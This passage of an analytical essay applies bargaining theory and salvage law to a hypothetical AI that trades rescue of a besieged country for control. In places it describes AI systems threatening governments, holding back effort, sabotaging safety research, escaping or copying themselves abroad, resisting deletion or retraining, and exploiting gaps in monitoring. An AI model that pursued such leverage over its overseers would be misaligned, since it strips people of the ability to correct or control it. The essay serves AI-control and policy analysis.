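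Even if the AI calls its offer final, it still prefers 55 points to 15, so it has every reason to keep talking if the government refuses. According to the survey by Binmore and colleagues, an opponent can dismiss such threats as "mere bombast" unless carrying them out would be in the bargainer's interest. Whether a threat is believed also depends on the bargaining procedure. The survey describes work by Avner Shaked on fast markets, where a bargainer can walk away as soon as the other side refuses an offer. Several outcomes are then possible, and in some of them the other side believes a threat that the offer is final.

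An advancing enemy could make an offer final by leaving no time for a reply. An AI that works faster than the cabinet might be able to time its last proposal so that the ministers have an hour to decide. (The ministers could try the same thing, but they would have to be confident about when the front would break.)

The same result can come about less dramatically. In the war example, the AI writes the plans, each with a list of restrictions to lift, and the officers approve or reject them. If the officers never propose their own terms, the AI makes all the offers. According to the survey by Binmore and colleagues, models in which only one side makes offers give that side all the bargaining power. The officers could weaken the AI's position by stating the restrictions first and asking for the best plan that respects them. The AI could still hold back effort, but the government would get a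 turn at making proposals.

### Would a government refuse out of pride?

People do not always accept the best offer they can get. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. A player who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, but many real players refuse offers they find unfair. If governments behaved like this, an AI that expected them to refuse a greedy offer would have to make a better one.

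One objection is that refusing costs little when the sums are small. Several early experiments raised the sum to as much as $100 without much effect. *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, a study in Indonesia, raised it to as much as three times the average participant's monthly spending. Responders became more willing to accept a given percentage, but proposers hardly changed their offers. Even then, participants did not consistently behave like purely selfish players.

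Refusals are hard to study if proposers rarely make low offers. Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues designed the experiment in *Stakes matter in ultimatum games* (2011) to produce many low offers, and used much larger sums than earlier studies. They ran it in eight villages in Meghalaya, in northeast India. Players were less likely to refuse a given percentage of the sum when the stakes were high, and Andersen and colleagues report that refusal rates approached zero as the stakes rose.

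The experiment also roughly tested whether poverty makes people accept worse terms. Andersen and colleagues randomly assigned players to start the game with or without wealth. Players without wealth refused less often, but the difference was small and not statistically significant.

These players gave up only a windfall when they turned down an offer, while a government that turns down the AI could lose nearly everything it has, which should make refusal even rarer. On the other hand, people may be angrier about having to pay to keep something that was already theirs than about a stingy share of free money, and a president might care about being remembered for not giving in. It is unclear how much weight to give such motives, but if refusals nearly disappear over sums far less important than survival, a government probably should not count on its pride to protect it from a final offer.

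Fairness may affect the division more when the two sides can negotiate freely. In *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) compared free negotiation with a game in which both players make a single demand at the same time. Players earned their disagreement payoffs, and about a quarter of the time one player's payoff was more than half of the total, so an even split would have left that player worse off than no deal. People took less advantage of a strong bargaining position than theory predicts. A human rescuer might therefore settle for less than the theory allows. An AI might do the same if it had learned human habits of bargaining, but this doesn't follow from Nash's or Rubinstein's theory.

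### Refusing in advance

A government might do better by making itself unable to accept bad terms. Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that a bargainer can gain strength by giving up freedom of choice. In one example, a buyer wants to pay only $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to them. The seller knows what it is worth to the buyer and can hold out for more. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with someone else and will lose $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would then cost the buyer $22,000, more than the house is worth to them. If the seller would rather sell at $16,000 than not sell, the buyer gets that price.

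The government could try the same thing by pledging to refuse any deal that leaves it with fewer than 45 points. If the AI believes the pledge, it should offer 45, since the remaining 55 are much better than the 15 it gets if the country falls. The government could even pledge never to trade control for help. An AI that wanted the country to survive for its own reasons might then help for nothing. Schelling notes that weakness can be an advantage in this way, because when a country can no longer help itself, others with a stake in its survival may have to take on the burden of saving it.

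However, the government would want to break its pledge as soon as it mattered. Suppose the AI offers 44 points to a government that has promised to refuse anything under 45. Refusing leads to conquest, which is worth 5 points to the government, so it will accept unless the penalty for breaking the promise exceeds 39 points. A pledge never to deal would need a penalty of more than 80 points, because the AI could offer as much as 85 and still be no worse off than without a deal. Few penalties are that large, and if the AI controls the country's institutions after the war, there may be nobody to enforce one.

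A third party doesn't necessarily solve this. Schelling points out that the seller could pay the other bettor a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. Similarly, a constitution might forbid the cabinet to lift the approval rule without a vote in parliament, but the members of parliament face the same army and would probably vote to lift it. A foreign ally that held one of the keys needed to remove the restrictions would be harder to persuade, because its own capital isn't about to fall and a freed AI might threaten it too.

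Being unable to make a deal is more convincing than promising not to make one. Schelling gives the example of time locks on bank vaults, which make it pointless to threaten the staff because they can't open the vault early. If engineers had built the AI's restrictions into hardware that took two months to replace, the government could not meet a demand from the AI to remove them within three weeks. The government would have to install such hardware before the crisis, and the AI would have to know about it. Schelling warns that being obstinate or unreachable is no use if the other side has already committed itself to its threat.

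The government can also limit what its negotiators may discuss. Schelling describes tariff talks about cheese and cars in which one side might threaten to raise an unrelated tariff. The threat is less useful if the other side's negotiators have authority to discuss only cheese and cars. Officers who may talk to the AI about targets and ammunition but not about oversight would have similar protection. The AI could still produce worse plans until someone with more authority intervened, and a desperate cabinet might intervene quickly.

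The AI can also use commitment, and may do so more convincingly. In another of Schelling's examples, a man threatens to stab himself on a stranger's porch unless he gets $10, and he is more likely to be paid if his eyes are bloodshot. A government that cannot verify the AI's goals can't rule out that the AI would rather see the country fall than work under the approval rule. Rasmusen describes a model by Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul in which there is a small chance that a bargainer is too stubborn ever to back down. Ordinary bargainers may then hold out too, and the two sides may agree only after a delay. A government with three weeks left can't risk a delay, so its inability to check the AI's goals could worsen its terms even if the AI would have settled for half.

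Commitment is most dangerous when both sides attempt it. Schelling imagines two parties who bargain by letter, with each letter binding once signed. If the letters cross and their demands are incompatible, the sale fails even though both parties wanted it. Similarly, a government would lose the war if it had built restrictions it could not remove and the AI would not work under them.

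## The AI's own alternatives and its competitors

The AI's alternative to a deal is whatever it could expect after the country's defeat. The war example put this at 15 points, assuming the conqueror would have some use for the system. Under an even split, each extra point the AI could expect after a defeat moves half a point of control from the government to the AI. An AI that expected nothing would get 47.5 points from the deal instead of 55, and one that expected 40 would get 67.5. The AI's alternative therefore matters about as much as the government's.

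### What the AI gets without a deal

The enemy might bomb the data centre, or capture it and delete the AI that had fought for the other side. It might also retrain the AI to serve its own army. Retraining could be as bad as deletion for an AI that cares about its goals, because the retrained system would pursue different ones.

The government could worsen the AI's prospects after a defeat by threatening to wipe it, much as retreating armies often destroy equipment they can't take with them. This threat is more credible than most, because the government would probably want to wipe the AI anyway to keep it from the enemy. If the AI had nothing to hope for after a defeat, the government's share would rise from 45 to 52.5. But the threat is weak if copies of the AI survive elsewhere. A commercial model that runs in a hundred countries may lose very little when one customer falls, unless each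 copy cares mainly about itself.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* examines the alternatives of a misaligned AI in peacetime. It describes a fictional model that does all of a company's software engineering in March 2028. The model wants to seize power but is too weak to take over even the company, so it mostly does its work and occasionally sabotages safety research where nobody will notice. By December the company has deployed a successor that can do all of its AI research, which eventually leads to an AI takeover. The first model gets nothing from the takeover unless the successor happens to serve the first model's goals.

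Redwood Research considers three reasons why a successor might do so, and finds all of them weak. The successor might have similar goals by default, but this doesn't help an AI that cares about itself, and the developer can vary the training to make it less likely. The successor might reward the older model for having helped it, but the two can't agree on terms before the successor exists. The older model might secretly shape the successor's training, but it would have to succeed at something its own developers had failed to do, with less feedback and while hiding the attempt. Redwood Research compares the older model to someone in a besieged city who considers betraying it in the hope that the attackers will reward them, a strategy that has worked for some traitors and not for others.

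An AI in this position should accept a fairly small offer from its developers, but it could get much more from a government at war. Suppose it has a 1% chance of getting all 100 points by its own efforts, so its fallback is worth 1. The government's is still worth 5, and splitting the remaining 94 points evenly gives the AI 48 in total. The AI gets this much because the government also has almost nothing to fall back on. Peacetime developers are in a much stronger position because they can say no and carry on.

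Redwood Research expects an AI's prospects to improve drastically once it can do all AI research. An AI with that ability is probably better at planning a takeover, and a company that hands its research to AIs gives them more power and watches them less. If the AI had an even chance of taking everything, it would refuse any deal worth less than 50 points, and an even split of the surplus would give it 72.5. An AI that always wants more resources might ignore offers and try to take over. One with modest goals might prefer a small, safe gain to a gamble.

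An AI that is too weak to take over may also have a deadline. If its developers plan to replace it next month, it has reason to settle soon, as a government does when an army is approaching. Redwood Research makes this argument without experimental evidence, and it depends on the AI's goals and its own estimate of its chances of taking over.

### Why security makes deals cheaper

Anything that makes it harder for the AI to get what it wants without a deal should reduce what it can demand. Suppose the AI has a 40% chance of escaping with the army's computers in the chaos of a defeat. This makes its fallback worth 40 points, and an even split leaves the government with 32.5. If better security cuts the chance of escape to 10%, the government gets 47.5, even though the military situation is the same.

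The security has to hold while the country is collapsing, when guards may have fled and nobody is reading the logs. If the AI would have to break off the talks to try an escape plan worth 40 points, the plan is an outside option. It gives the AI no leverage because it is worth less than the 55 points the AI expects from a deal.

Better alignment also reduces what the AI can demand. An AI that partly wants the country to survive loses something itself if the country falls, and victory gives it part of what it wants. A government or company therefore has a selfish reason to invest in security and alignment even if it thinks a catastrophe is unlikely, but it must invest before the crisis.

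### How much the AI needs people

The AI's alternatives also depend on how well it could manage without human labour, chips and power stations. In Mohseni's model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. Without human help the AI could produce only a fraction θ of what it could produce with it. If humans take a share x, the AI keeps 1 − x, so it prefers cooperation as long as

1 − x > θ

This means humans can get at most 1 − θ of the resources. For example, if the AI could manage 60% of its output alone, humans could get at most 40%. This limit doesn't depend on the AI's capability, because a more capable AI produces more both with humans and without them.

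Mohseni then asks when people can be as well off as they were before AI existed. If AI makes resources three times as productive in human hands, people need only a third as much. An AI that doesn't care about them will leave them that third only if it depends on them for more than a third of its output. This is the paper's first proposition, leaving aside the minimum share people need to keep working at all.

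People have a second source of leverage if they can damage the AI when talks fail. If the damage is a fraction γ of the AI's full output, the most people can get rises to 1 − θ + γ. With θ = 0.8 and no damage, they get at most 20%, which is less than the third they need. If they could destroy another 20% of the AI's output, the limit would be 40%. The AI would then keep 60%, but it could have had 80% if people had left it alone, so it is accepting less to avoid harm. Because γ is a fraction of the AI's full output, it shrinks as that output grows, unless people's ability to do damage grows as fast.

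In Mohseni's second proposition, an AI with all the bargaining power leaves people with only what they would have if talks failed, or the upkeep that keeps them working if that is more. With one set of numbers from the paper, failed talks would leave people with half of what they had before AI. The AI would therefore give them that half, which takes only about 13% of the resources. This holds even if the AI could produce nothing without them.

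A peaceful deal can therefore be better for both sides than a breakdown and still leave people worse off than if they had never met the AI. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of assumptions. In 62% of them, some division would have left both sides better off than they would have been without each other. When the AI didn't care about people, the bargain achieved this in only 37%. The AI's bargaining power explains the difference. The percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not probabilities.

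In the war example, the enemy reduced the government's position from 90 points to 5, and the AI played no part in that. If the government had never met the AI, it would still be facing an outcome of 5. By this standard, any rescue that leaves the government with more than 5 is an improvement, however greedy the AI is. The standard becomes important if the AI helped cause the danger, which could happen if it also works for the enemy.

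Mohseni's broader conclusion, that people lose their leverage as AI improves, assumes that more capable AI needs people less, loses less in a conflict with them, bargains better and can do them more harm. Mohseni defends these assumptions but doesn't derive them. People would keep some leverage if AI still needed them for some tasks. And if an AI left people's resources alone when talks failed, people could lose the benefits of cooperation but would not end up worse off than before.

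The model mostly treats all humans as one party and all AI systems as another, which makes it hard to apply to one desperate government. Humanity as a whole could refuse to supply chips, but an AI refused by one government may get them elsewhere. Similarly, AI systems as a group could refuse to rescue the country, but if only one refuses, a competitor may take the job.

### Rival AIs bidding for the job

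The rival suppliers Mohseni considers are human. If an AI can buy something it needs from any of several identical groups, each group gets only its disagreement payoff, however badly the AI needs the input. If one group asked for more, another could ask for slightly less and win the sale, and this undercutting would continue until selling brought no gain over the disagreement payoff.

The same argument applies when the sellers are AI systems. Suppose two identical AIs could each save the country, and each would get 15 points if it stayed out. If one asks for 55, the other can offer 50, and so on down to 15. The government then keeps 85 points, even though its position without any AI is as bad as before. Competition keeps bottled water cheap in the same way. If the second AI has a better fallback, worth 30, the first can win the job by asking for just under 30, and the government keeps at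 least 70.

A rival can reduce what the leading AI can demand even if it is less capable. Suppose the leading AI has a 90% chance of winning the war and its rival has a 60% chance. Both would accept 15 out of 100 points of control after a victory, and the government gets 5 points if it loses. Hiring the rival is then worth 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 5 = 53 points to the government. The leading AI has to match this, so it can demand only about 42 points, compared with 95 if it had no rival. If the rival had only a 10% chance of winning, the leading AI could demand about 86.

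Competition also helps the government tell whether a condition is technically necessary or something the AI wants in return for its help. If a second AI produced an equally good plan that kept the approval rule, the first AI's demand to lift the rule would look less like a technical requirement.

Playing two AIs against each other might not work if they are copies of one model. Mohseni notes that copies, or AIs run by one developer, may bargain as a single party. Copies that want the same thing for the world gain nothing by undercutting each other, though copies that each want their own chips would have a reason to compete. So the government can't tell how many parties it is bargaining with by counting the systems it runs. If the copies do act together, the government might still be able to pay one of them to reveal the arrangement, since it only has to persuade one.

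*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) gives a more optimistic account of competition, but the account fails for the same reason. In its model, superintelligences are strong enough to take whatever people produce, but people can move to a rival's territory. Suppose taking everything is worth 10 to the local AI now and 2 in each later period, once people have fled, while taking a moderate amount is worth 6 every period. An AI that values the next period at least half as much as the present takes the moderate amount. This restraint disappears if the AIs collude, if one of them is far stronger than the others, or if people cannot leave. The restraint also requires a rival that would take less, which the model assumes. A government with enemy troops three weeks away doesn't have time to wait for an AI to value its future business.

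Switching takes time even when a good rival exists. The government would have to connect the new AI to its sensors and drones, test it and retrain its officers. If rescue loses 10% of its remaining value each day and switching takes two weeks, about 23% of the original value is left. A rival that asks for 15% of that leaves the government with about 19% of the original value, so the first AI can ask for about 80%. A government that had run both systems on real data from the start could switch much faster, though it would have paid for two systems in peacetime.

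Low bids are also a bad sign if nobody can verify the bidders' goals. An AI that plans to seize everything after the war doesn't care how little the contract promises it, so it can ask for less than an honest one. Suppose full control is worth 100 to the government, and defeat or betrayal is worth −100. If an AI asks for 30% of control and has an 80% chance of winning and keeping its word, its help is worth 0.8 × 70 − 0.2 × 100 = 36. Free help from an AI with a 60% chance is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20. The government should therefore compare the bidders' reliability before how much control they ask for, though it finds reliability hard to judge.

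### How close the rivals are

The leading AI has less leverage if another model is nearly as capable. Most of the recent measurements of this gap compare the best closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Open-weight models matter especially to a government at war because it can keep a copy on its own machines that no foreign company can withdraw.

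The research organisation Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general capabilities index. The gap of 8 points is about the same as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, which matter more in a war.

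*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark.

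The lag depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, intentionally or not, so the private benchmarks are probably a better guide to performance on unfamiliar problems. Wars present many such problems, but none of these benchmarks measures the ability to win a war.

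Even so, a gap of three to ten months suggests that no model stays far ahead for long. The rival may already be good enough for some military work. Epoch AI reports that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned published Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each. If the enemy has no advanced AI, a model from last spring might be enough to stop it, though the enemy can download open-weight models too. If the enemy is using the latest closed model, the government may need the same one, and that model's developer has much more leverage.

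### One AI and two sides in a war

The government also has to worry about other buyers of the AI's help. Mohseni's result about human suppliers applies here unchanged, because an AI that wants chips can get them from either side. If two equally strong countries are at war over something worth 100 points, each has an even chance of winning without AI, so the war is worth 50 to each. If only one country gets the AI's help, that country wins for certain. If both get it, their chances are even again.

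Once one country has a deal, the other gets 50 minus the price if it accepts and 0 if it refuses. An AI that makes each country a final offer can therefore charge each almost 50 points and end up with nearly everything, though neither country is any closer to victory. If the AI splits the gains evenly with each, both countries pay 25 and keep 25. Auctioning a deal to only one country doesn't protect the winner either. Both would bid up to 100, because winning the auction is worth 100 more than losing it.

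Neither country faced certain ruin before the AI arrived. The AI created that prospect by being available to the other side, so the countries' desperation is both a result of the bargain and a reason for it. Each country prefers its deal to refusing, but both would have been better off if the AI had never existed. The difference between Mohseni's two standards matters most in this situation.

An AI might find it hard to serve both sides. Each government would suspect it of leaking plans, and might switch it off after learning that it also served the other. An AI confined to the government's own machines would have to escape before it could offer the enemy anything. A company with customers in both countries could serve both sides more easily, and so could the users of an open-weight model, although nobody would then have to obtain anything in return for the AI.

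The two countries could protect themselves by agreeing not to buy. This would leave each with the 50 points it had before, but each would be tempted to break the agreement in secret, since the only buyer wins the war. Mohseni points out that suppliers keep their leverage if they control an input jointly. An agreement among the countries that make the chips might be easier to keep, because there are fewer of them and they may not be at war.

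That would still leave open who benefits. In one of Mohseni's calculations, a small group that controls what the AI needs stays better off than before AI until the AI can produce more than 92% of its output without humans. The rest of the population falls behind much sooner unless the AI cares a great deal about them. Mohseni attributes the difference to the assumptions that the rest have less bargaining power and more to lose in a conflict. A poor country that is at war and has no chip industry would probably be in the second group.

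### Offers and threats

If an AI tells a government "give me more chips and I will hold the front", that sounds like an offer, while "give me more chips or I will help the enemy" sounds like a threat. The usual way to tell them apart is by what happens if the government refuses: refusing an offer leaves it where it would have been without the AI, and refusing a threat leaves it worse off than that.

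The meaning of "without the AI" is less clear when the government already owns the system. A refusal to write war plans takes nothing away if the baseline is never having had an AI, but it is a threat if the baseline is the service the government paid for and had been getting. Similarly, if a fire brigade asked for half the house before turning on the hoses, most householders would see that as a threat rather than an offer.

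Another test is whether the AI would still do the harmful thing if it knew the government would never pay it to refrain. An AI that could earn chips by working for the enemy might do so anyway, in which case the government is competing with another buyer. An AI that gains nothing from helping the enemy would threaten to do so only because it expects the government to pay. A firm policy of never giving in should discourage such threats, but it won't affect an AI that could earn chips from the enemy.

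One objection to making any deals with AI systems is that if a government is known to pay, AIs have more reason to make threats and to acquire the means to carry them out. Redwood Research favours publicizing deals so that later models learn about them from their training data and believe that people keep their promises. Those models could also learn that being dangerous is rewarded. Redwood Research thinks it is plausibly right to pay only AIs that really were scheming and can help, but that policy gives nothing to an AI that never schemed.

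Refusing every deal also has a drawback, because it leaves a misaligned AI with no better option than to hide its goals or fight. It seems possible to avoid some of the problem by making only deals that reduce the AI's leverage. A developer could reasonably have a policy of compensating an AI for revealing its own misalignment or a security flaw it could have used, since the AI gives up leverage by doing so. The same policy would never allow loosening controls in return for a rescue, because that would increase the AI's leverage.

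A government about to fall would find this policy hard to keep, for the same reason it can't keep a pledge to refuse bad terms. It might not even know it had broken the policy, because officers who relax the rules to get better plans may believe they are fixing a technical problem.

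## Why the price would be paid in control

The fifth premise is that the AI would ask for control rather than money. Some kinds of control are much harder to take back than others, so the danger depends on which kinds the AI gets.

### What the government could take back

The table ranks six things the AI might ask for, from the easiest to take back to the hardest.

| What the AI gets | How the government could take it back | What it could not undo |
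|---|---|---|
| Money in a government account | Freeze the account | Anything the AI has already bought |
| A compute allowance in a government data centre | Give the chips other work | Whatever the AI worked out while it had them |
| Freedom to act within the task | Bring back the approval rule | Actions the AI has already taken |
| Less monitoring | Turn the monitoring back on | The gap in the records |
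| A say in training its successors | Return to an older version | Any influence that nobody notices |
| Copies outside the government's reach | Ask whoever hosts them to delete them | Any copy that it can't find |

The order is rough, and details can change it. For example, a compute allowance on a foreign company's servers might belong near the bottom.

Less monitoring is worse than it looks because it makes the other rows harder to judge. If nobody watches the AI for a week, the government can start watching again, but it won't know whether the AI copied itself abroad that week. The government could replace a successor that the AI had helped to train, but only if it had reason to suspect the successor and could manage with a less capable system.

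### Why a promise is not enough

Suppose the government and the AI agree on the even split from the war example, 45 points for the government and 55 for the AI, and the government promises to hand over the AI's 55 points after the war. Once the enemy has left, the government would lose 55 points by keeping the promise and very little by breaking it. It could even argue that the promise was never binding because the government had no real choice.

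The AI can't sue, and it can foresee all this before it agrees. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that the government will keep its word and an 80% chance that it will cut the power. The promised 55 points are then worth only 11 to the AI, less than the 15 it expects if the country falls. The government would have to promise more than 75 points to make the rescue worthwhile, and it would be even more tempted to break a bigger promise.

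This is a commitment problem, like the one an enemy faces when it offers surrender terms. It hurts the government too, since the AI has no reason to save a country that won't keep its promise. Both sides would therefore prefer that the government hand over what it promised before the rescue.

Payment in advance doesn't help the AI much if the government can take it back. Money in a government account amounts to another promise, because the government can freeze the account after the war. An AI that the government can no longer switch off doesn't have to rely on such promises, and it can protect anything else it was given, such as chips. The concessions at the bottom of the table are therefore the most reassuring for the AI and the most dangerous for the government, because the government can't take them back.

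However, giving the AI its freedom in advance exposes the government to the same problem in reverse, because the AI may then not bother to fight the war. The two sides could reduce this risk by trading small amounts of control for small successes at the front, although repeated concessions have dangers of their own.

The argument also wrongly assumes that every payment the government can't take back gives the AI power. If the AI wants to support a charity, the government can send the money today. It can't get the money back, but it can switch the AI off as easily as before. The same is true of computing time that the AI has already used on a harmless project of its own.

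The argument that the AI would demand control is strongest if it has long-term goals that nobody can satisfy in advance. Unlike an AI that would be satisfied with a donation, an AI that wants to shape the country over the next century has to keep running, with its goals intact, to make sure that this happens.

### What rescuers at sea accept as payment

Captains of sinking ships have long made promises to rescuers that the ships' owners later regretted. The law of salvage, which governs rewards for rescue at sea, is one way to check how much of this argument applies to human rescuers.

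In *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (1996), a lecture on unfair pressure in commercial bargaining, the Australian judge Richard Cooper describes the loss of the steamship *Medina*. In 1875 it was carrying 550 pilgrims to Jeddah when it hit a rock in the Red Sea. The passengers and crew climbed onto the rock, which rose only six feet above the water and barely had room for them to stand. The captain of a passing ship, the *Timor*, demanded £4,000 to take them to Jeddah, as much as the pilgrims' fare for the whole voyage. He turned down £2,000 and refused to let an arbitrator set the price. The *Medina*'s captain agreed to pay the £4,000, and everyone arrived safely.

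The *Medina*'s owners then refused to pay, and the English courts sided with them. The appeal judges found the price exorbitant and thought the captain had been in no position to refuse it. The *Timor*'s owners got £1,800 instead. Cooper lists the demand in the 1903 case of the *Port Caledonia* and the *Anna* as another that was clearly extortionate.

Article 7 of the 1989 Salvage Convention gives courts a similar power. A court may annul or change a contract if someone signed it under the influence of danger and its terms are unfair, or if the payment is far too large or too small for the work. Lennox-King explains in *Laying the Mark to Port and Starboard* that the rescuer need not have caused the danger, or even have known about it. In ordinary contract law, by contrast, unequal bargaining power isn't enough to cancel a deal, and the pressure must be illegitimate. If the salvage rules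 applied on land, a government that had signed away control with an army three weeks from the capital would have a strong case for not handing it over.

This supports the first step of the argument. People who make promises to escape ruin do try to get out of them, and judges may well think they are right to.

Human rescuers have kept going to sea anyway, because the same law also protects them. A rescuer who saves a ship without a contract is still entitled to a reasonable reward. Kennefick (2025), in *The Just Price in Salvage Contracts*, argues that courts can correct a price simply because it is unjust, whether too high or too low. Rescuers also have a lien, a legal claim on the ship, so they don't have to rely on the owner's goodwill.

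With this protection, rescuers can afford to wait for their money and have little reason to ask for command of the ship. They usually work on terms of "no cure, no pay", earning nothing unless they save something. Most use a standard contract called Lloyd's Open Form, which leaves the price to arbitrators in London after the rescue.

Lennox-King also describes what happened when the protection failed. After several oil spills in the 1960s and 1970s, governments began to turn damaged tankers away from their ports. Rescuers sometimes had to sink these ships at sea, which destroyed the property their reward would have come from, and they became less willing to help. Like the AI in the war example, they complained that a rescuer who can't secure a reward has little reason to attempt the rescue.

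Taking the reward immediately doesn't always work either. In *Post v. Jones*, rescuers made a bargain with the master of a wrecked ship and carried its cargo from the Bering Strait to New York. The US Supreme Court refused to uphold the bargain, which the master had accepted to get to safety, and allowed the rescuers half of what they had saved. Having the cargo didn't protect the rescuers because the court had power over them. An AI that had escaped the government's control might not have to answer to any court.

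An AI might therefore demand control mainly because, unlike human rescuers, it has no lien and no right to a reasonable reward. Extending salvage law to AI wouldn't necessarily help, because someone who already has a contractual duty to help usually can't claim a salvage reward, and the government could say that defending the country was already the AI's job.

### What the agreement leaves open

Even a government that means to hand over only a little control may find it hard to say in advance how much it is handing over. In 1986 the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart built a theory of ownership on the fact that no contract can cover every situation. In their theory, the owner of an asset has the residual control rights, the right to decide how to use it in situations the contract doesn't cover.

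Suppose a publisher pays a printer for 10,000 copies of a book and suddenly needs 5,000 more, but the contract doesn't mention a second printing. If the printer owns the press, it can ask for a very high price. If the publisher owns the press, it can order the extra copies and find someone else to run the press if the printer objects.

Economists call the printer's behaviour hold-up, where one party demands better terms once the other has sunk costs or become dependent. A publisher who expects it may never launch the book. Grossman and Hart argued that ownership matters because it affects what people are willing to invest before they know how things will turn out.

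An agreement for a military rescue leaves far more undecided than a printing contract does. Suppose it lets the AI move drones along the northern front but requires it to ask before attacking a town. A week later, an enemy general radios the AI to offer a local ceasefire, or the only way to stop a column of tanks is to flood a valley full of farms. Nobody planned for these situations in the agreement, and there may be no time to amend it.

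The default then determines who decides about the ceasefire and the valley. The government decides if the AI must ask before doing anything that isn't on the list, and the AI decides if it may do anything the list doesn't forbid. Two agreements with nearly the same list could therefore put different parties in charge of the war.

Grossman and Hart assumed that courts would enforce ownership. Without a court, residual control belongs to whoever can physically impose a decision, so the off switch is especially important. While the switch works, the government can overrule the AI in any situation, including ones nobody foresaw. But if switching the AI off would cause the front to collapse, the government may be unable to use its right to decide.

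The theory even suggests a reason to give the AI residual control when it hasn't asked for it. In Grossman and Hart's model, it can make sense for the party whose hard-to-specify efforts matter most to own the asset. If victory depends on the AI finding tactics that no officer would think of, that party could be the AI. However, a bad owner in their model does nothing worse than charge too much or invest badly, and the model was not meant to cover an owner who might take over the country.

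### Autonomy that the job requires

The AI may never need to demand anything. If a missile will reach the capital in 90 seconds and an officer needs two minutes to approve an interception, the government will have to drop the approval rule, even if it is certain that the AI is loyal. The need for secrecy also reduces human oversight, because a plan that fewer people review is harder for the enemy to steal.

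The most serious objection to using bargaining theory here is that the AI may need some of the control to do the job. Suppose that it needs 40 of the 100 points of control to win the war, and that the government can't take them back afterwards. Under the even split, the AI ends up with 55. The first 40 are a means of doing the job, and only the other 15 are a price. A government in a stronger bargaining position could keep those 15 points, but not the 40. If winning takes 70 points, the AI gets more than the even split would give it, and no bargaining could raise the government's share above 30.

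A rival AI would reduce what the first one could demand, but it would need the same freedom to act, because it too would have to intercept the missile within 90 seconds. More tolerable surrender terms from the enemy would reduce both the AI's demands and its need for that freedom, because a government that could live with those terms might choose a slower and safer defence.

Autonomy as a means of doing the job is mostly a problem for engineers and officers. They could approve types of action in advance rather than one at a time, so that the AI could shoot down missiles without asking but could not attack anything on the ground. They could also limit its autonomy to one stretch of the front, or to one week. Each measure reduces how much control the AI needs to do the job.

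The two kinds of autonomy are hard to tell apart when an AI simply submits a plan with a list of restrictions to lift. It can help to look for a substitute that would do the same military job while giving the AI less control:

- The AI asks to work without monitoring because approvals are slow. The government could drop the approvals and keep complete logs for officers to read later, which would hardly slow the AI down.
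- The AI asks for copies abroad in case the enemy bombs the data centre. An ally could store a locked copy that only the government can start.
- The AI asks to train its successor. This is unlikely to win a war that will be over in three weeks, so it is probably a price.
- The AI asks for the approval rule to go permanently. The government could suspend it until the fighting stops.

If the AI rejects a substitute that works equally well, it probably wants the control itself. Accepting the substitute is much weaker evidence of its motives, because an AI that plans to seize power after the war can agree to anything.

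It may not matter to the people who live under the result whether the AI bargained for its power or received it for military reasons. The argument's conclusion could therefore come true even if the fifth premise is wrong about what AIs demand. Bargaining theory is most useful for estimating the control an AI gets beyond what the job requires, so it will underestimate the AI's total control if the job requires a lot.

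### Paying an AI without giving it control

Several researchers have suggested ways to pay an AI that would leave people in charge, mostly with peacetime developers in mind.

Since an AI isn't a legal person and can't enforce a contract, Redwood Research proposes a foundation whose trustees would represent its interests. The developer would donate money to the foundation for the benefit of a particular AI. The trustees would consult that AI and spend the money on anything legal that didn't endanger humanity. The AI would have to trust the trustees instead of trusting the developer to pay later.

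A third party would hold most of the money in escrow until the AI had met the conditions. In Redwood Research's version this could take a long time, because people would wait until society was stable and they had much better tools for understanding AI systems before using stored records to check whether the AI had secretly cheated. The AI would have a reason to behave in the meantime, since it would get its money only if humans were still in control.

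*Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* proposes combining large payments of this kind, made after the danger has passed, with small immediate payments that must not create any risk. For example, people might give an AI some computing power in a secure environment or spend money on a cause it cares about, but they would never give it resources that it could freely use to take over.

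The proposal includes a simple model of when the AI should cooperate. Let C be the value of the payment to the AI, and let T be the value it places on AIs taking over. Let p be the chance that humans stay in control even if this AI works against them, and let d be how much its opposition adds to the chance that they lose. The AI should cooperate if

C × p > (T − C) × d

Suppose T is 100, C is 20, p is 80% and d is 10%. The left side is 16 and the right side is 8, so the AI cooperates. If it thinks people are only 50% likely to pay, the payment is worth 10 to it. The left side is then 8 and the right side is 9, so it works against them.

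The autonomy that a war requires makes this worse. If the AI commands the drones, its opposition might add 30 percentage points to the chance that humans lose, and p might fall to 60%. A payment of 20 would then no longer be enough, even if the AI were sure to receive it, because the left side would be 12 and the right side 24. The payment would have to exceed 33. So a government that gives the AI more freedom for purely military reasons may also have to pay it more to stay loyal.

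### What would work within days

A government with three weeks left couldn't create such a foundation. Redwood Research would like one to exist soon, but warns that it could be hard to bind the trustees to their mission because the legal system isn't set up for this. If a foundation already existed in a neutral country, though, the government could send it money within a day, and would have trouble getting the money back after the war.

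The trustees could release some of the money as soon as the enemy withdrew, because anyone can see whether the capital has fallen. Rescuers at sea are similarly paid for a ship that is still afloat. The trustees would have to keep the rest until someone could check whether the AI had planted hidden code in the army's computers.

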